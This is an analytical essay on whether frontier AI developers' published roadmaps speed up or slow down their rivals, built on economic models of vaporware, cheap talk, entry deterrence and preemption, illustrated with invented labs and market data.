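# Does publishing frontier AI roadmaps slow or speed the race between developers?

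## What a model roadmap tells rivals, and what racing means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete for customers, capital and staff. They also make some of their plans public. OpenAI has published dated goals for its research, and other developers have named release dates, described data centers they plan to build, or said they would hold a model back. A roadmap is a public statement of what a developer plans to release or achieve, with dates or an order of steps.

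It is hard to predict how rivals will respond to a published roadmap. Suppose an invented laboratory, Ash, announces in March that its next model will come out in September, while its rival, Birch, plans to release its own in November. If Birch had expected Ash's model in June, it can keep its testing schedule. If it had expected nothing from Ash before the following spring, it may drop some tests to release its model in August. Or Birch's managers may decide that Ash will have signed up the customers they wanted, and move their engineers to another product. Much depends on what Birch believed beforehand, whether it trusts Ash, and whether Ash's lead is contestable, meaning that Birch could still overturn it by speeding up.

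### Five kinds of announcement

Developers' roadmaps contain very different kinds of statements. Rivals have reason to treat them differently, partly because outsiders can check some sooner than others.

| Kind | What Ash might announce | When outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product date | The next model goes on sale in September | In September |
| Research target | By 2028 Ash's models will do the work of a research team | In 2028, if Ash defined the target precisely |
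| Computing or training plan | Ash is building a one-gigawatt data center for its next training run | The building, within months; the training run, hardly at all |
| Capability warning | An unreleased model can find serious flaws in widely used software | At once, if Ash shows the evidence |
| Promise to delay | Ash will wait six months before training a larger model | Only with access to Ash's computers |

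Economists call a product date a preannouncement, a firm's statement about a product before customers can buy it. If the firm does not expect to meet the date, the product is vaporware. Capability warnings belong here, though they are not strictly plans, because a developer that describes a danger in its unreleased model also reveals something about its progress.

In practice, these kinds of information appear together. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, the company wrote that it had finished training a model named Claude Mythos, warned of the model's cybersecurity risks, and described a cautious release beginning with a small group of users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). A rival reading it would have learned about Anthropic's progress, worries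 and timing from one document.

### What counts as racing

Racing means spending more, releasing earlier or cutting safety work because of what a rival is doing or seems about to do. A developer that buys more chips because their price fell is not racing, however large the order.

The definition covers three quantities that an observer can measure separately: investment in capabilities, release dates, and safety work. Safety work might be measured in weeks of testing or as a share of staff and computing power. These quantities can change independently. Birch can move its release from November to August, ahead of Ash, without spending more, by dropping three months of tests. If Ash instead promises a six-month delay, Birch might postpone its own release too and use the time to train a larger model. Releases would then come later while spending rose. Anyone who says that an announcement "slowed"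 a rival therefore has to specify which of the three changed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm wants to be first and divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of winning, while safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they shift it towards speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. In a market with few competitors, a richer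 firm may increase both speed and safety.

The trade-off is an assumption of the model, so the result cannot show that real laboratories cut tests when they feel pressed. It is still a reason to keep the three measures separate, because higher spending can come with either more or less danger.

Some writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reject the word "race" altogether. Two of their objections are that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so readily that a developer that runs ahead often speeds up its competitors. The first objection doesn't apply to racing as defined here, which only requires a developer to change its pace because of a rival. The second is harder to dismiss, because a developer that publishes a research target may also hint to its rivals about what is possible.

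### Who reads a roadmap

Developers usually share their roadmaps with customers, investors, potential hires and governments in mind, rather than rivals. Customers want to know whether something better is coming before they sign a contract. Investors want signs that their money will buy a lead, and researchers weighing a job offer look at ambition and computing power. Governments need to plan rules, electricity supply and defenses. But a company cannot tell a million customers a date without competitors finding out, and even a private briefing may leak. The same is true of public warnings. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from the fact that they reach both the defenders who can reduce the danger and competitors anxious to learn whether they are falling behind.

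So Birch has to interpret a sentence that Ash probably wrote for someone else. Ash may have picked an optimistic date to keep its customers, or stressed a danger because it wants a government's help. Having several audiences can also keep Ash somewhat honest. Ash may want customers to think the new model is close and Birch to think it is far off, but it can't convey both with one public date.

### How a rival decides what to believe

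The economic models in later sections treat a belief as a probability, and updating as changing that probability after news. Suppose Birch thinks Ash is equally likely to be on track for September or delayed until spring. If Ash is on track, it always announces September. If it is late, it still announces September half the time, to keep its customers waiting. In 100 such situations, Ash would announce September 75 times and be on track in 50 of those. After hearing the announcement, Birch should therefore put the chance that Ash is on track at 50 in 75, or 67%. That chance would stay at 50% if Ash always bluffed when late, and would rise to 100% if Ash could not bluff.

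Whether 67% is enough to make Birch rush depends on the stakes. Suppose rushing costs Birch $60 million and saves it $100 million of business if Ash is on track, but nothing if Ash is late. Birch should then rush whenever it puts the chance that Ash is on track above 60%. The announcement raised Birch's estimate from below that threshold to 67%, so it now rushes instead of keeping its pace.

The example assumes how often a late Ash bluffs. Theorists prefer to derive such numbers by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of plans at which neither side has reason to adjust further. If Birch answers every announcement with a rush, for instance, a late Ash may find that bluffing hurts it more than it helps, and bluff less. Announcements then become more believable, which gives Birch even more reason to rush after hearing one. At an equilibrium these adjustments have stopped, because neither side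 would gain by changing its plan while the other's stays the same, and each side's beliefs match what the other really does.

Ash can bluff because its date is cheap talk, a statement that is free to make and nobody can check at the time. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for a statement about one's own plans. The statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if the speaker, once believed, has good reason to carry it out. When a friend tells you which restaurant they will meet you at, the statement passes both tests. Ash's date fails the first, because Ash would want its customers to believe in September even if it were running late.

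A promise to hold back can fail both tests. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two partners each earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, while a partner who slacks alone earns 8 and leaves the other with 5. Each earns more by slacking, whatever the other does. A partner who says "I will work hard" therefore wants to be believed but has no reason to keep the promise. It is debatable whether AI developers are in this position. A laboratory that fears a catastrophe might prefer joint caution even to winning alone, and would then want to keep its promise if it expected its rival to do the same. But it would want the rival to hold back even if it planned to press on, so the first test remains a problem. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still help a good deal in such a case.

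Verifiable disclosure works differently because the audience can check the statement, so the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses the example of restaurant hygiene scores. If posting a score is easy, the cleanest restaurants will post theirs. Customers then think worse of those that post nothing, so the best of the remainder post too, and so on until only the dirtiest stay silent. In theory, customers end up learning as much from silence as from a posted score. But this reasoning assumes that everyone wants to look good, and a laboratory with a close rival may prefer to look slow, so its silence is harder to interpret.

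Most roadmaps fall in between. Nobody can check a release date before it arrives, but a company that keeps missing its dates loses credibility. In the economist Kartik's model of communication when lying carries some penalty, senders almost always exaggerate, but listeners still learn something.

Ash can prove that it owns a building full of chips, but it cannot prove in March what it will do in September. It can, however, arrange to be worse off if it departs from its plan, which economists call commitment. The scientific background to the economics Nobel Prize (2005), which Thomas Schelling shared, gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they will not retreat. A laboratory could commit to speed by signing contracts with penalties for late delivery, or to restraint by giving outside inspectors control over when a training run may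 begin. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), in its account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that a firm which convincingly commits to a slower, safer course should lead its competitors to slow down as well. A blog post alone would rarely be convincing enough.

### What rivals would have believed anyway

The effect of an announcement is the difference between what rivals do after it and what they would have done without it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026, rivals already knew a good deal about the model. Nolan's report on the leaked draft had appeared twelve days earlier, and Anthropic had confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". The April announcement's effect on competitors therefore includes only their response to what it added.

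Large computing projects are also difficult to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), a collection of research, tracks construction through satellite images and permits, and the largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on other information about these sites, including company disclosures. A rival can therefore see a competitor's capacity coming even without an announcement. Work inside the buildings is harder to see. In the theoretical paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a detection lag, and a long lag lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. A roadmap has the most to add by shortening this lag.

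In the example of Ash and Birch, the announcement's effect depends heavily on what Birch already believed. If a leak had already made Birch 90% confident that Ash was on track, the same announcement would raise that confidence only to 95%. Birch would already have been rushing, so the announcement would not change its behavior.

If Ash regularly publishes its dates, bluffing as before, Birch may rush more or less often than if Ash never published them, depending on how likely Birch initially thinks it is that Ash is on track. If Birch starts at 50%, it never rushes without roadmaps, but with them it rushes after each announcement, in 75 cases out of 100. If Birch starts at 70%, perhaps because Ash has kept up a fast pace of releases, it always rushes without roadmaps. With them, it rushes only in the 85 cases out of 100 in which Ash announces a date (70 in which Ash is on track and 15 bluffs).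 In the other 15, Birch infers from Ash's silence that there is no hurry.

This can also mislead anyone studying real companies. In both cases, Birch rushes after every announcement and never after a silence. An observer who compared only announcements with silences would conclude that roadmaps speed Birch up, which would be wrong in the second case.

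## Announcements that keep customers waiting and entrants out

An announcement can slow a rival by making the rival's product look less profitable. Customers may put off buying from Birch because they have heard what Ash will sell in September, or a firm that has not yet entered the market may conclude that Ash will leave no room for it. Both are forms of deterrence, which means causing a rival to stay out, give up or invest less. Much of the research on them was written with computer companies in mind, because that industry has a long history of announced products that arrived late or never.

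### Customers who wait

A customer who hears about a better product has to weigh its extra benefit against going without a product until it arrives. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, a working paper published in a journal in 2010, treat this as a choice over two periods. A buyer who takes the existing product now uses it in both periods and cannot switch later. Suppose it is worth 8 a period to her, or 16 in all. If she waits, she gets nothing in the first period, and 8 plus some extra benefit in the second. She should wait only if she expects the extra benefit to exceed 8. If a strong new product would bring 10 extra and a weak one 4, and she thinks the two equally likely, she expects 7 and buys now. If the firm announces a strong product and she believes it, she expects 10 and waits.

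Firms gain more from such delays when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Telephones have this effect, and so do computer operating systems, because a popular system attracts more software. A companion paper, *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005), models two customers who arrive one after the other. Suppose each gains 3 if the other uses the same product, and the new product, if it turns out weak, is worth only 2 more than the old one. If the first customer has already bought the old product, the second does better by buying it too, and the new product sells to nobody. If the first customer waited, both can buy the new one, so one delayed purchase brings in two sales. A strong product could win the second customer even if the first had bought the old one, so the firm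 that depends on the delay is the one with the weak product.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had shown in 1986 that, in markets like these, even an honest announcement can determine which technology survives. In their model, firms' announcements are true and customers believe them. Customers who wait for the new technology are better off, but their choice can leave earlier buyers with a product that few others use. It can also lead later customers to choose the new technology even if they would have preferred the old one.

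Customers can also respond to an announcement by buying immediately. In Levy's model (*Vaporware*, 1996), a firm promises an upgrade that will work with its current product, and customers buy the current product early so that they are in the right network when the upgrade comes. The rival loses sales in this case too.

Dranove and Gandal (2000), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, measured the effect of a real announcement. DVD players went on sale in the United States in early 1997, and that September the retailer Circuit City announced a competing format called DIVX. Its players would also play DVDs, but its own discs would lock 48 hours after the first viewing unless the customer paid again. Circuit City gave no firm date and did not begin test marketing for nearly a year, yet Dranove and Gandal found that the announcement slowed DVD adoption. Conditions were favorable for deterrence because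 Circuit City was the country's leading seller of home electronics, four large studios had promised it films, and few people wanted to own the losing kind of player. DVD still won, and Circuit City abandoned DIVX in 1999.

Announcing a successor can also reduce sales of a firm's current product, which is known as the Osborne effect. The name comes from the Osborne Computer Corporation, which made an early portable computer and went bankrupt in 1983. In the usual account, buyers stopped ordering the existing machine once they heard about the next one, although later accounts dispute how much the announcement mattered. A newcomer with nothing on sale doesn't run this risk, so it can talk about its plans more freely than an established firm.

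### Entrants who stay out

The second kind of deterrence works on a firm that has yet to commit its money. Suppose Ash is the incumbent and Cedar, a start-up, is deciding whether to enter its market. If Cedar enters, it will earn 10 if Ash has no new version of its product coming and lose 5 if Ash does. Cedar thinks the two equally likely, so it expects to gain 2.5 and enters. It would stay out only if it put the chance of a new version above two thirds, because it would then expect to lose money.

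Whether an announcement can lift Cedar's estimate that far depends on how many incumbents bluff. Imagine 100 firms in Ash's position. Fifty have a new version and announce it. Some of the other fifty bluff by announcing one too.

| Incumbents without a new version that bluff | Announcements | Chance that an announced version is real | What Cedar expects from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% | −5 |
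| 20% | 60 | 83% | −2.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 67% | 0 |
| 80% | 90 | 56% | +1.7 |
| All | 100 | 50% | +2.5 |

An announcement can deter Cedar only if at most half of the incumbents without a product bluff. At exactly half, Cedar would break even by entering and might as well stay out. This limit depends on Cedar's initial beliefs. If Cedar had initially put the chance of a new version at one in four, announcements would stop deterring it once more than one in six of the incumbents without a product bluffed. A firm with a record of frequent releases can therefore bluff more often and still deter entry than a firm from which nobody expects much.

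If incumbents lost nothing by bluffing, every incumbent without a product would try it, because at worst Cedar would enter, as it would have anyway. Cedar would then ignore all announcements, including the true ones (the bottom row of the table). So when the starting odds are even, announcements deter entry only if incumbents stand to lose something by bluffing.

*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) describes a market in which bluffing works without any such cost. The incumbent knows whether it will have a new version, but customers and the potential entrant do not. An incumbent without one imitates an incumbent that has one, which in the model means selling the same quantity of its current product. Nobody can tell the two apart, so the entrant relies on the odds it started with and stays out if they make entry unprofitable. In the example, Cedar would stay out only if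 it thought from the beginning that a new version was more than 67% likely. Since the announcements carry no information, Cedar is deterred by its own uncertainty, and it would enter against any incumbent it could see was bluffing.

The deception can hurt customers even when the new version is real, because they would pay less for the current version if they knew a better one was about to replace it. In the article's supplemental materials, Haan calculates the harm when half of all incumbents have nothing new. Customers of a firm that does have a new version pay 25% more for the current one than they would if fully informed, and they get half as much benefit from it. Averaged over both kinds of incumbent, customers lose about 6%.

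Haan then adds an earlier stage, at which the incumbent decides whether to pay for research that may fail. An incumbent that can bluff after a failure has less to lose by trying, so it will sometimes pay for research it would otherwise have skipped. An announcement that keeps one firm out may therefore coincide with higher spending by the firm that made it, and total spending could rise or fall.

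Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) also study announcements aimed at competitors. According to Choi and colleagues, firms in their model use vaporware to dissuade others from developing competing products, and the model takes the penalty for a false announcement as given. Bayus and colleagues also collected data on 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Dranove and Gandal report that slightly more than half of these shipped within three months of the announced date, and more than a fifth had not shipped nine months after it. Bayus and colleagues describe the relation between development cost and accuracy as curved, so the same increase in cost changes accuracy more for some products than for others. The delays gave rivals in those years good reason to discount announced software dates, but the data can't be used to count how many firms were bluffing, because ordinary engineering trouble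 also makes products late.

### When silence deters better than speech

So far Cedar has worried only about whether Ash has a product. It may also wonder whether anyone wants such a product, and Ash's plans are evidence about that. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) builds its model on the idea that an incumbent's announcement warns the entrant of competition but also reveals that the incumbent thinks the market is worth pursuing.

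Suppose the product has an even chance of bringing in 100 or nothing, depending on whether there is demand for it. Two sellers would split the 100, and development would cost Cedar 30. Ash has researched the market and develops the product only if its findings are favorable.

If Ash's research is right 90% of the time, Cedar learns from an honest announcement that it will have to share the market, but also that demand very probably exists. Cedar expects revenue of 45 (90% of 50) and enters. If Ash never announces its plans, Cedar sees a 45% chance of sharing a good market and a 5% chance of having one to itself. It expects revenue of 27.5, less than its costs, and stays out.

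Now suppose Ash's research is right only 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Cedar learns almost nothing about demand from Ash's announcement. It learns mainly that it would face a competitor, so it expects 27.5 and stays out. If Ash keeps quiet, Cedar expects 36.25 and enters, because it has a fair chance of finding a good market that Ash has overlooked.

The example leaves out Cedar's own market research, which Ofek and Turut include, but it follows their logic. They find that incumbents that forecast the market poorly are inclined toward vaporware and may announce plans they don't intend to carry out. Incumbents that forecast well prefer to stay silent even when they are developing the product, which Ofek and Turut call "suddenware". Both results hold when the incumbent gains little from telling customers. When it forecasts well and gains a lot from customers who wait, it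 announces its plans truthfully.

Those waiting customers have not bought anything yet, so the entrant can still compete for them. The *Technical Appendix for Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (2012) notes that a larger pool of waiting customers encourages the entrant to do more research and development. An announcement that persuades customers to wait can therefore fail to deter the entrant. Entrants may also have reasons to keep their own plans quiet. In a model by the economist Heiko Gerlach, an established firm can respond to an entrant's announcement by cutting its prices and taking the customers first.

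The incumbent's forecasting ability may matter a great deal among AI developers. When a laboratory known for good judgment announces that it will build a certain kind of system, competitors learn that people who understand the field expect it to work and sell. By Ofek and Turut's logic, such a laboratory would deter competitors more by saying nothing.

### What makes bluffing costly

Reputation is the restraint on misleading announcements that economists have studied most closely. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm develops two products in succession, and customers learn the quality of the first before they hear about the second. When the firm announces the second, it has no later product to sell, so it no longer needs to protect its reputation. It wants customers to wait for the product whether or not it is good, so they ignore the announcement. Customers would ignore any one-off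 announcement for the same reason.

If a firm promises high quality for its first product and delivers low, customers conclude that it is probably not very innovative, and fewer of them wait for its next one. Losing those customers hurts a capable firm more, because its next product will probably be better. Choi and colleagues find that firms above a certain level of ability admit when their first product is weak, while firms below it lie. Customers can't tell which kind of firm they are dealing with, but they know that some announcements are honest, so they only partly discount them. On average, the announcements help customers, at least in markets without network effects.

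By the same reasoning, a rival reading roadmaps could give more weight to a date from a developer with strong products still to come. But the argument assumes that the developer will need to be believed again. A laboratory that believed its next model would settle the race would have little reason to protect its credibility, like the firm with its last product.

Levy's model gives a less flattering account of reputation. A firm promises an upgrade that it can deliver early, at a middling date or late, and only the firm knows which. Customers start with some belief about the timing and revise it if the promised date passes without an upgrade. If they are trusting enough at first, the late firm promises the early date. The middling firm does the same only if customers would forgive it afterwards. If they would take a missed date as a sign that the firm is the late kind, the middling firm tells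 the truth. The late firm still lies, because the customers it gains early make up for being exposed later. Bluffing is profitable only if people expect honesty, so Levy describes successful vaporware as "cashing in" on a reputation. A good record therefore can't fully reassure a rival, since the record is what would make a lie profitable.

Missing an announced date may harm a company more now that many people watch for it. Mukherjee argues in *Product Introduction Strategies in the Age of Social Media* that alert consumers and news media increase the penalty for vaporware after the fact. AI developers have missed dates too, and they face similar scrutiny. But a developer is penalized only if it is caught misleading people, and one that is two months late can usually point to a real technical problem or extra safety testing.

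Antitrust law is a weaker restraint. In the 1960s, IBM announced its System/360 computers long before they were available, and the US Department of Justice later accused it of making premature and predatory announcements. In a 1983 book defending IBM's conduct, Franklin Fisher and two co-authors argued that truthful advance information helps competition, and that a firm that lied would ruin its reputation. Farrell and Saloner's model counters the first argument, because it shows that a true announcement can tip a market with network effects. Levy's model casts doubt on the second, because some firms in it gain by lying even though customers find out.

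Microsoft faced similar complaints in the 1990s. A competitor's operating system, DR-DOS 5.0, came out in April 1990 to good reviews. Within a month, as Dranove and Gandal recount, Microsoft reported that it was developing MS-DOS 5.0, with nearly all of the same new features, but it did not release the product until June 1991. When the government and Microsoft settled an antitrust case in the mid-1990s, opponents of the settlement asked the court to make the Justice Department investigate such announcements. The department argued that a preannouncement breaks antitrust law only if it is "knowingly false" and helps the firm gain, keep or use market power.

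Few roadmaps would fail that test. Levy's bluffing firms would fail because they know their true dates, but a court would need evidence of what they knew. An executive who announces September, hoping to meet it but privately expecting November, has not clearly lied. Farrell and Saloner's honest announcers would pass even if their announcements did harm. Dranove and Gandal noted in 2000 that the law was unclear, and that some lawyers thought even truthful preannouncements might violate it.

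Investors may instead push companies to exaggerate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has cautioned listed companies against "AI washing", or overstating their investments in AI. A company could also understate its investments to avoid informing competitors, which is sometimes called "AI hushing". *Caught up in the AI rat race*, an undated study, tests which of the two competition encourages. It compares each company's rank among its peers in reported AI investment with its rank in actual AI investment. To separate the pressure of competition from other influences, it looks at times when AI breakthroughs or state tax credits for research increased that pressure from outside.

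More pressure led to more overstatement. The effect disappeared among companies with strong reasons to guard proprietary information. Companies that overstated raised more capital than those that reported accurately, but they ran less efficiently and were slightly less innovative in AI.

The study covers past investment at listed companies in general, so it is only indirect evidence about release dates at AI laboratories. A frontier developer also has investors to impress and secrets to keep, and the study suggests that these motives have opposite effects. Still, bold roadmaps that appear alongside fierce competition did not necessarily cause it, because some of the boldness may be a result of the competition. If exaggeration brings in capital, it may also fund more spending on the next model, whatever its effect on the rival.

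### Why AI customers and laboratories are harder to deter

Waiting makes sense in the model by Choi and colleagues because a buyer can't switch later. If she could, the customer who valued the existing product at 8 a period would use it now and move to the new one when it arrived, so no announcement could persuade her to wait. Many AI customers can switch almost this easily. They pay by the month or by the amount of text they process, and a programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a setting.

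The best direct evidence on switching comes from *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), which examined daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Customers took up new models fast, and demand settled within weeks of a release. Popular applications also used several models at once. For example, the coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied most on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but sent much of their work to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and other developers' models.

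Fradkin's OpenRouter data probably overstate how easily customers switch models, because the service exists to make switching easy. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and lean towards programming and role-playing applications. Even on OpenRouter, demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed strong although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much and scored higher on a coding benchmark (73% against 60%). Customers who stay with a model they like when a rival scores better may not be easily swayed by a rival's promises either.

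The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 is also relevant to the Osborne effect. Customers switched to it from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competitors' models, so Anthropic was mostly replacing its own product. If Anthropic had announced the model months ahead, its own customers would have been the most likely to wait for it. But they would have had little reason to, because customers who pay for each use gain nothing by stopping work until the next model arrives.

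Customers who don't wait for an announced model could still leave a rival when it launches, and a rival that expects this might invest less. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, March 2026) reported little sign of such losses. It used mobile-app data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 to compare the 30 days before each of 15 major launches with the 30 days after. The total number of daily users rose around every launch, by 13.7% on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3. ChatGPT's market share fell from 89% to about 79% over the period, but its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million.

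These figures do not show that launches caused the growth. The market was expanding quickly, so most 30-day windows would have shown an increase with or without a launch, and the windows around neighboring launches overlap. A launch may also have slowed a rival's growth, which a before-and-after comparison can't reveal. Cohen and colleagues looked at mobile apps, so they did not observe business contracts. The data do rule out a market in which each launch visibly takes users from the other assistants. A laboratory whose user numbers keep rising through its competitors' launches has little reason to abandon its next model because it hears of another one.

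This could change. Cohen and colleagues point out that saved memories, conversation histories and custom instructions make it harder to start again with another assistant, and that growth will eventually slow. Businesses may already be easier to persuade to wait than individuals are. A bank about to sign a two-year contract and rebuild its software around one model is much more like the buyer in Choi and colleagues' example than a subscriber who can leave next month is. If Ash's roadmap persuades the bank to wait until September, Birch could lose the whole contract.

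Entry deterrence applies even less to established laboratories, because they have already entered the market. In the earlier example, Cedar stood to earn 10 or lose 5. If those figures subtract a cost of 6 for staff and computers, which Cedar has now spent and cannot recover, continuing yields 16 if Ash has no new version and 1 if it has. Cedar does better by continuing than by quitting in both cases, so no announcement can make it leave. But an announcement can still affect money that a laboratory has not yet committed. A laboratory that would never leave the market might cancel a video model or a planned data center after hearing that a competitor was far ahead.

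OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sunk far more money than Cedar, and they rarely face a choice between staying and leaving. Google has another reason to stay because its assistant protects an advertising business worth over $260 billion a year, as Cohen and colleagues observe. Roadmaps are more likely to deter start-ups that have not yet raised the money for a frontier model. But the cost of computing power and the incumbents' access to hundreds of millions of users would discourage many of these entrants even if nobody announced anything.

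## Announcements that prompt a rival to release first

A laboratory that stays in the market can still choose when to release its next model. If customers tend to stay with the first good product they try, each laboratory wants to release before the other, even if its model needs more work. Economists call this preemption: moving earlier than planned in order to be first. An announced date can prompt a rival to release early, but it can also prevent an early release if the rival had feared an earlier date.

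### Why dates move forward

Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, are each preparing to release a model. The market grows by $10 million for each month before the first release, because later models are better. It is therefore worth $30 million if the first release is in month 3 and $120 million if it is in month 12. The first firm to release takes 70% of the market and the second takes 30%. If both release in the same month, they split it equally.

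If both released in month 12, each would earn $60 million. But Birch could release in month 11 and take 70% of $110 million, or $77 million. That would leave Ash with $33 million, so Ash would rather release in month 10 and earn $70 million. Each move makes sense for the firm that makes it, and they can keep undercutting each other until both reach month 3, when releasing a month earlier would bring only $14 million. Each then earns $15 million, a quarter of what it would have earned in month 12.

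Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms equally well off. As long as leading is more profitable than following, one firm will move earlier to take the lead, and each such move reduces the profit from leading. The result does not generally extend to markets with more than two firms.

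They also found that both firms may wait until the late date that suits them best if preempting gains them little. Preempting would gain little against a rival that can respond immediately. If Birch kept a finished model ready to release on the same day as Ash's, Ash would get half of $110 million by releasing in month 11 and half of $120 million by waiting until month 12. This outcome depends on the firms watching and responding to each other. In the earlier model in Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), firms fix their dates in advance and always adopt a technology at different times.

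### A known date against an unknown one

Now suppose that Ash can't change its release date, perhaps because it is waiting for a data center to open. Birch doesn't know the date and thinks it is equally likely to be any month from 6 to 12. Releasing later would give Birch a share of a larger market but increase its risk of coming second.

| Birch's release month | Chance that Ash is first | Birch's average earnings ($ million) |
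|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 35.0 |
| 6 | None | 40.3 |
| 7 | 1 in 7 | 42.6 |
| 8 | 2 in 7 | 43.3 |
| 9 | 3 in 7 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 4 in 7 | 40.0 |
| 11 | 5 in 7 | 36.0 |
| 12 | 6 in 7 | 30.4 |

Birch's best choice is month 8. If Ash releases in month 6 or 7, Birch gets 30% of the smaller market, which is $18 million for month 6 and $21 million for month 7. If Ash also releases in month 8, Birch gets $40 million, and in the other four cases it gets $56 million.

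If Ash announces month 12 and can prove it, Birch moves to month 11 and earns $77 million. If Ash announces month 6, Birch moves to month 5 and earns $35 million, compared with $30 million for releasing in the same month as Ash or $18 million for releasing later. Birch always releases a month before the announced date. An announced date of month 10 or later therefore delays Birch's release, month 8 or earlier brings it forward, and month 9 leaves it unchanged.

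If Ash announced every date truthfully, Birch would release anywhere between month 5 and month 11, but still in month 8 on average. So in this example, roadmaps make Birch's release date vary more without making it earlier or later on average.

The result changes if Birch wants to be first for reasons other than money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes its rivals are less careful and hurries to release before them. The paper argues that this raises the danger for everyone, since each developer can believe it of the others. Suppose Birch would pay $20 million to avoid Ash releasing first. If Birch doesn't know Ash's date, its best release month moves from 8 to 6. If it does know, it still needs to release only one month before Ash, so its average stays at month 8. A rival with this fear therefore releases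 later, on average, when it knows the date.

### What silence comes to mean

A firm gains by announcing a late release date but loses by announcing an early one. If Ash plans to release in month 12 and says nothing, Birch releases in month 8 and Ash gets 30% of $80 million, or $24 million. If Ash announces the date, Birch waits until month 11 and Ash gets $33 million. With a month 6 date, Ash releases first and earns $42 million by saying nothing, but announcing would lead Birch to release in month 5 and leave Ash with $15 million.

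Birch can work this out too. If Ash would have announced month 10, 11 or 12, its silence means the date is between months 6 and 9. Birch then does best by releasing in month 6, which earns it $39 million on average, against $37.8 million for month 7. But if Birch releases in month 6 whenever Ash is silent, Ash does better to announce a date of month 8 or 9 as well, because Birch would then wait until month 7 or 8. Eventually Ash stays silent only when its date is month 6 or 7. The same kind of unraveling happens when restaurants post their hygiene scores, with a late date here corresponding to a good score.

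Ash loses from this on average. It would earn $32.4 million across the seven possibilities if it never discussed dates, compared with $26.1 million under the pattern of speech and silence just described. Ash would like to be known for never announcing dates, but it would be tempted to make an exception whenever it was running late.

In practice, Ash's silence is less alarming than this, because Birch can't be sure that Ash has set a release date or could prove it. Ash might also be keeping quiet so that customers don't put off buying its current model.

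### Dates that are false or can change

If Ash can lie freely, it will claim month 12 whenever its date is month 8 or later, because it earns more if Birch holds back. If its date is earlier, Ash will be first anyway, so it loses nothing by making the same claim. Since Ash would claim month 12 whatever its date, Birch learns nothing from the claim and releases in month 8, as it would if Ash had said nothing.

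Ash may also want to announce too early a date so that customers wait for its model. Suppose Ash will release in month 10 but tells customers to expect the model in month 6. If Birch believes the claim, it releases in month 5, and Ash earns $15 million (30% of $50 million) instead of the $27 million it would have earned by telling the truth. The lie would have to bring in at least $12 million extra from customers to be worthwhile. Vaporware is therefore riskier against a rival that can release earlier than against one that can only stay in the market or leave.

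Announcing a true date can also fail to reassure a rival. Suppose Ash plans to release in month 12 and says so, and Birch settles on month 11. Ash can now earn $70 million by moving to month 10, compared with $33 million by staying at month 12. If Birch sees the change in time, it moves to month 9, and the two keep choosing earlier dates, back toward month 3. If Birch needs several months to react, Ash may be able to release first. Either way, Birch has reason to ignore the announcement unless Ash shows that it cannot release earlier.

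A competitor deciding whether to rush has more reason to worry that a laboratory will release before its announced date than after it, although observers usually worry about delays. A laboratory waiting for a half-built data center can offer some reassurance that it will not release early, because satellite images show the construction, but it can offer much less if its model is already finished.

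### Telling customers also tells the incumbent

*Announcement, Entry, and Preemption When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (Gerlach, 2004) studies an entrant that can announce its product to stop customers from tying themselves to an incumbent, for example by signing long contracts. But the incumbent may respond to the announcement by cutting its prices.

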